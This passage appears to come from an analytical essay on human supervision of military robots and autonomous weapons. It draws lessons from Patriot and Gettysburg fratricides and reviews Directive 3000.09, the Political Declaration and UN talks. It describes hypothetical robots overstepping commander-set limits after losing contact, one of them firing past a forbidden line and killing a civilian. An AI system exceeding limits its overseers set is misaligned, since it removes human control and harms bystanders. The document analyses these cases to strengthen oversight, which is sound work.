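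The Navy's scepticism also had limits. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells crews to get more aircraft to look at a silent contact. But it adds that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule might well have shot down the Tornado too.

#### The Gettysburg inquiry

In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea during fighting with the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The two crew members ejected. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. The Navy released its findings on the incident in December 2025.

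According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The Houthis responded sooner than expected to American strikes, so commanders reassigned returning jets to defend the ships. People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and two that were still flying appeared as "unknown". The inquiry cited a "false belief" that the data link and IFF were working properly. Task & Purpose reports that the inquiry called the shootdown "preventable" and found that physical and psychological factors may have reduced the watch team's grasp of events.

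TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some of them systemic, so it would be wrong to blame supervision alone. But as in the loss of the Tornado, people relied on an identification system without knowing that it had failed. After the Tornado was shot down, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test of the system with a controller after every take-off. A supervisor of robots needs similar warnings. If a drone stops sending the positions of friendly soldiers, her map should mark the last known positions as out of date.

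### How far Patriot's history applies to robots

Hawley's analysis covers one weapon, Patriot, and rests mainly on two failures. It cannot show how often crews correctly stopped the computer from firing, so it is weak evidence of how well they supervised overall. The crews also had very little time and no way to inspect the target in person, whereas a squad leader searching a building can often pause her robot and check. A one-minute delay does little harm in much of what ground robots do today, such as carrying supplies.

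Patriot's software compared flight paths with criteria that engineers had written down and an expert could learn. A supervisor must rely mainly on tests and experience to learn where a neural network fails, which makes Hawley's demand for expertise harder to meet. If modern software makes fewer mistakes, supervisors also get less practice at catching them.

The lesson about modes applies most directly to armed robots. Suppose a squad leader's robot is authorized to fire automatically at anyone it identifies as hostile, and she has locked its weapon as a precaution. If she unlocks the weapon only to be ready, the robot could fire at once, as the Patriot launcher did. Designers can prevent this by making the robot switch back to asking for approval before it fires whenever somebody unlocks its weapon. She would then need to give a separate order, with "fire" in its name, to allow automatic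 shooting.

Training time is a bigger obstacle. Patriot crews were specialists, and the Army still did not give them enough practice. Supervising robots will be one task among many for an infantry sergeant, who can't spend two years learning it. Armies will therefore have to limit what her robots can do without approval, or give the job to specialists who stay in it. Before supervising armed robots, she should at least have to pass a test in which the robots make mistakes she has not seen before.

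## What military rules ask of the human supervisor

Military rules also require training, but they don't specify how well a supervisor must perform. The three most important texts here are a US Defense Department directive, a political declaration that more than 50 states have endorsed, and a draft from United Nations talks. In different ways, they call for a supervisor who knows the system's limits, sees the relevant facts, has time to decide and can stop the action, but none requires a person to approve every shot.

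### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, this wording has not changed since the first version in 2012. The Arms Control Association says neither version defines "appropriate levels". The vague phrase can cover both a missile battery with seconds to act and a drone that can circle for an hour, but it doesn't give testers a measurable standard.

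Other parts are more specific. A weapon must complete an attack within a time and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input. Its controls must show trained operators what they need to do and what the system will do by itself. That requirement addresses the confusion over "ready" that led a Patriot unit to shoot down an F-18 in 2003. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained and make sure they understand the system's limits, including what an enemy could do to it.

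Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Two exemptions depend on the human role:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself, but someone can intervene. It is exempt if it attacks only objects, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles. For bases and crewed platforms, the attack must also be massed or leave little time to respond.

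The second exemption relies on a supervisor during fast attacks, when she is least able to supervise. It depends on what the design lets her do, even if she cannot do it in practice, so it could cover what Hawley considered human control in name only. The directive does not mention automation bias, and a robot that proposes targets could similarly count as semi-autonomous even if its supervisor approves every proposal without checking it.

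The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles. If the squad leader's search robots carry no weapons, it does not apply when they wrongly mark an area "clear", even though that mistake could get one of her soldiers killed. *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not bind the CIA either.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

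### The 2023 Political Declaration

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, including the software on an unarmed search robot.

Under the declaration, states should train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand what the systems can and can't do. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias. States should give each system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life and build in safeguards, such as a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration refers to a responsible human chain of command but does not set a level of human control for any particular decision.

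### The UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations were still debating what it meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

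The wording has weakened over time. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a draft from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without human judgement and control. In the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), human judgement and control is "needed" for lawful use, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures.

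In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep the detailed measures in a later draft, which required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). But American and Russian diplomats then had several safeguards removed, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays reporting by the Washington Post. 谭 of Xinhua reports that the cuts also included the requirements for predictable and reliable operation. Losing predictability matters most to a supervisor, because she can't learn the limits of an unpredictable weapon.

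The experts adopted the shortened report by consensus on 4 September. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts of such a system could change from one attack to the next. An unarmed drone that finds targets for another unit's gun might then count as part of a weapon. The drone's supervisor would need to know what the gun's software does with the drone's reports.

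In November a conference of the treaty's members had to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The ordinary law of war still applies to these weapons, but the talks have produced no binding rule on how much control a person must have.

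### What the supervisor must be able to do

This table compares what the texts provide for each of the supervisor's four needs. The UN column uses the December 2025 draft, whose measures are more detailed than the declaration's but have no legal force.

| The supervisor must | Directive 3000.09 | Political Declaration | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the system's limits | Certified training that covers enemy interference | Training on limits and automation bias | Training, realistic testing and steps against automation bias |
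| See the relevant facts | Clear controls and feedback on the system's status | No requirement for displays | "Understandable" interfaces |
| Have time to decide | No minimum; attacks must stay within a set time and area | Nothing specific | No minimum; limits on duration, area, targets and number of attacks |
| Be able to stop the action | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Safeguards such as switching the system off | Timely deactivation, or a weapon that disables itself |

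All three texts require training, but none sets a pass mark, such as the share of planted errors a supervisor must catch. A service could certify a supervisor simply for completing a course. Similarly, Patriot crews passed Table VIII by handling situations in which nothing was misleading.

The rules are also vague about what the supervisor must see. The directive requires feedback on the system's status, which could mean its mode and battery level but not the evidence behind an identification. It also calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can examine, but these people could be engineers at a base rather than the supervisor.

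The facts can also change after she approves an attack. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to ban the weapons' use against people. Limiting targets to such objects would leave supervisors with fewer changes to watch for, although a tank's crew may still surrender.

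Time is the biggest omission. Suppose the squad leader spends 60% of her time helping other robots, 15 seconds at a stretch. An armed robot warns her that it will fire in ten seconds unless she stops it, and she needs five seconds to judge the target. She has enough time if she is free, but if she is busy, she has enough only when her current task will end within five seconds, which is true one time in three. Overall, 40% of the shots go ahead without her judgement. With 20 seconds' warning, she could judge them all.

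A robot can have clear controls, a trained supervisor and a working veto even when the warning is too short for the supervisor to decide whether to use it. Armies should therefore measure how long supervisors need to make that decision under a realistic workload, and count a veto as human control only if the warning is longer than that. If an attack leaves too little time, commanders should set limits beforehand and not claim that someone will judge each shot.

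The supervisor also needs a working radio link to stop a weapon. The UN draft allows for this by accepting weapons that destroy or disable themselves. That may prevent further harm, but it does not let the supervisor save someone she recognises as a civilian. Without the link, she can influence the weapon only through the limits she set earlier.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues argue that armies should plan for this situation and replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The ICRC, for example, still uses the older term in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement to the November conference. That term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues draw four common elements from earlier work: people with enough training and information, a way to intervene in time, a predictable and reliable system, and clear accountability. They understand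 control as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does.

Critics raise three main objections to constant human oversight. It needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a person loses the speed that was one reason for using the machine. And armies assign responsibility through command, in which a superior delegates tasks without directing every step.

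Meaningful human command extends mission command to machines, so the commander sets the intent and limits and the robot chooses the method. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023, along with the related idea that a commander would specify in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. She borrowed this idea from the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

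Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional evacuation. A robot vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to surgery and offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses a partly hidden one and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The robot repeats the orders back and sets off.

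The robot first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The robot reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through and replies, "Detour approved", and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Delegation works well here. On a one-hour journey, the detour takes about 70 seconds longer than the limit allowed, and waiting for permission could have taken longer than that. The commander could also keep fighting the battle instead of watching the robot drive.

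### Responsibility without influence

The approval came too late to influence the robot's decision to take the detour. This illustrates the strongest objection to meaningful human command, that a commander who can't follow events may bear responsibility for them without being able to affect them. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues the underlying point that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control.

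The objection is more serious for an armed robot. Suppose the squad leader orders one to protect her soldiers and not to fire beyond a certain street. The robot loses contact with her, classifies someone on the far side as a gunman and puts protecting the soldiers ahead of the limit. If it kills a civilian, she may be held responsible for a shot she had forbidden.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make the decisions that lead to a machine being deployed, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Commanders already answer for subordinates they can't see. They influence events through training, clear orders and limits, and the wider unit provides further checks. In the story, the army had trained, tested and certified the robot for evacuations, and the commander had chosen the route and accepted the risks. The unit could also review the robot's actions afterwards to check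 whether it had followed the commander's intent.

This is a good response to the claim that nobody would be responsible. It is less convincing about influence, because the commander's influence depended on the limits and the robot relaxed one of them. The comparison with human subordinates is also limited, because a robot, unlike a soldier, can't answer for ignoring an order, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines.

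Their proposal would be stronger if commanders had to separate preferences from firm limits. A robot that loses contact could then exceed a preferred journey time but never a limit on where it may fire. The existing texts already contain similar limits for weapons. The directive requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits to break off or get further input, and under the UN draft, a system should not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Firm limits let a commander keep some influence after the link fails, provided engineers have tested that the robot stays within them.

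The texts leave open how to divide responsibility when several people contribute to a mistake. The UN draft rules out transferring responsibility to machines and calls for individual accountability. The directive requires appropriate care from anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon. In the example with the ten-second warning, the squad leader missed the shot, her commander gave her too many robots, and the developer chose the warning time. Blaming only her would be unfair, and the next supervisor would still get only a ten-second warning. Investigators could judge her part more fairly if the robot recorded what her screen showed, how long she had, and whether a stop command could have reached it.
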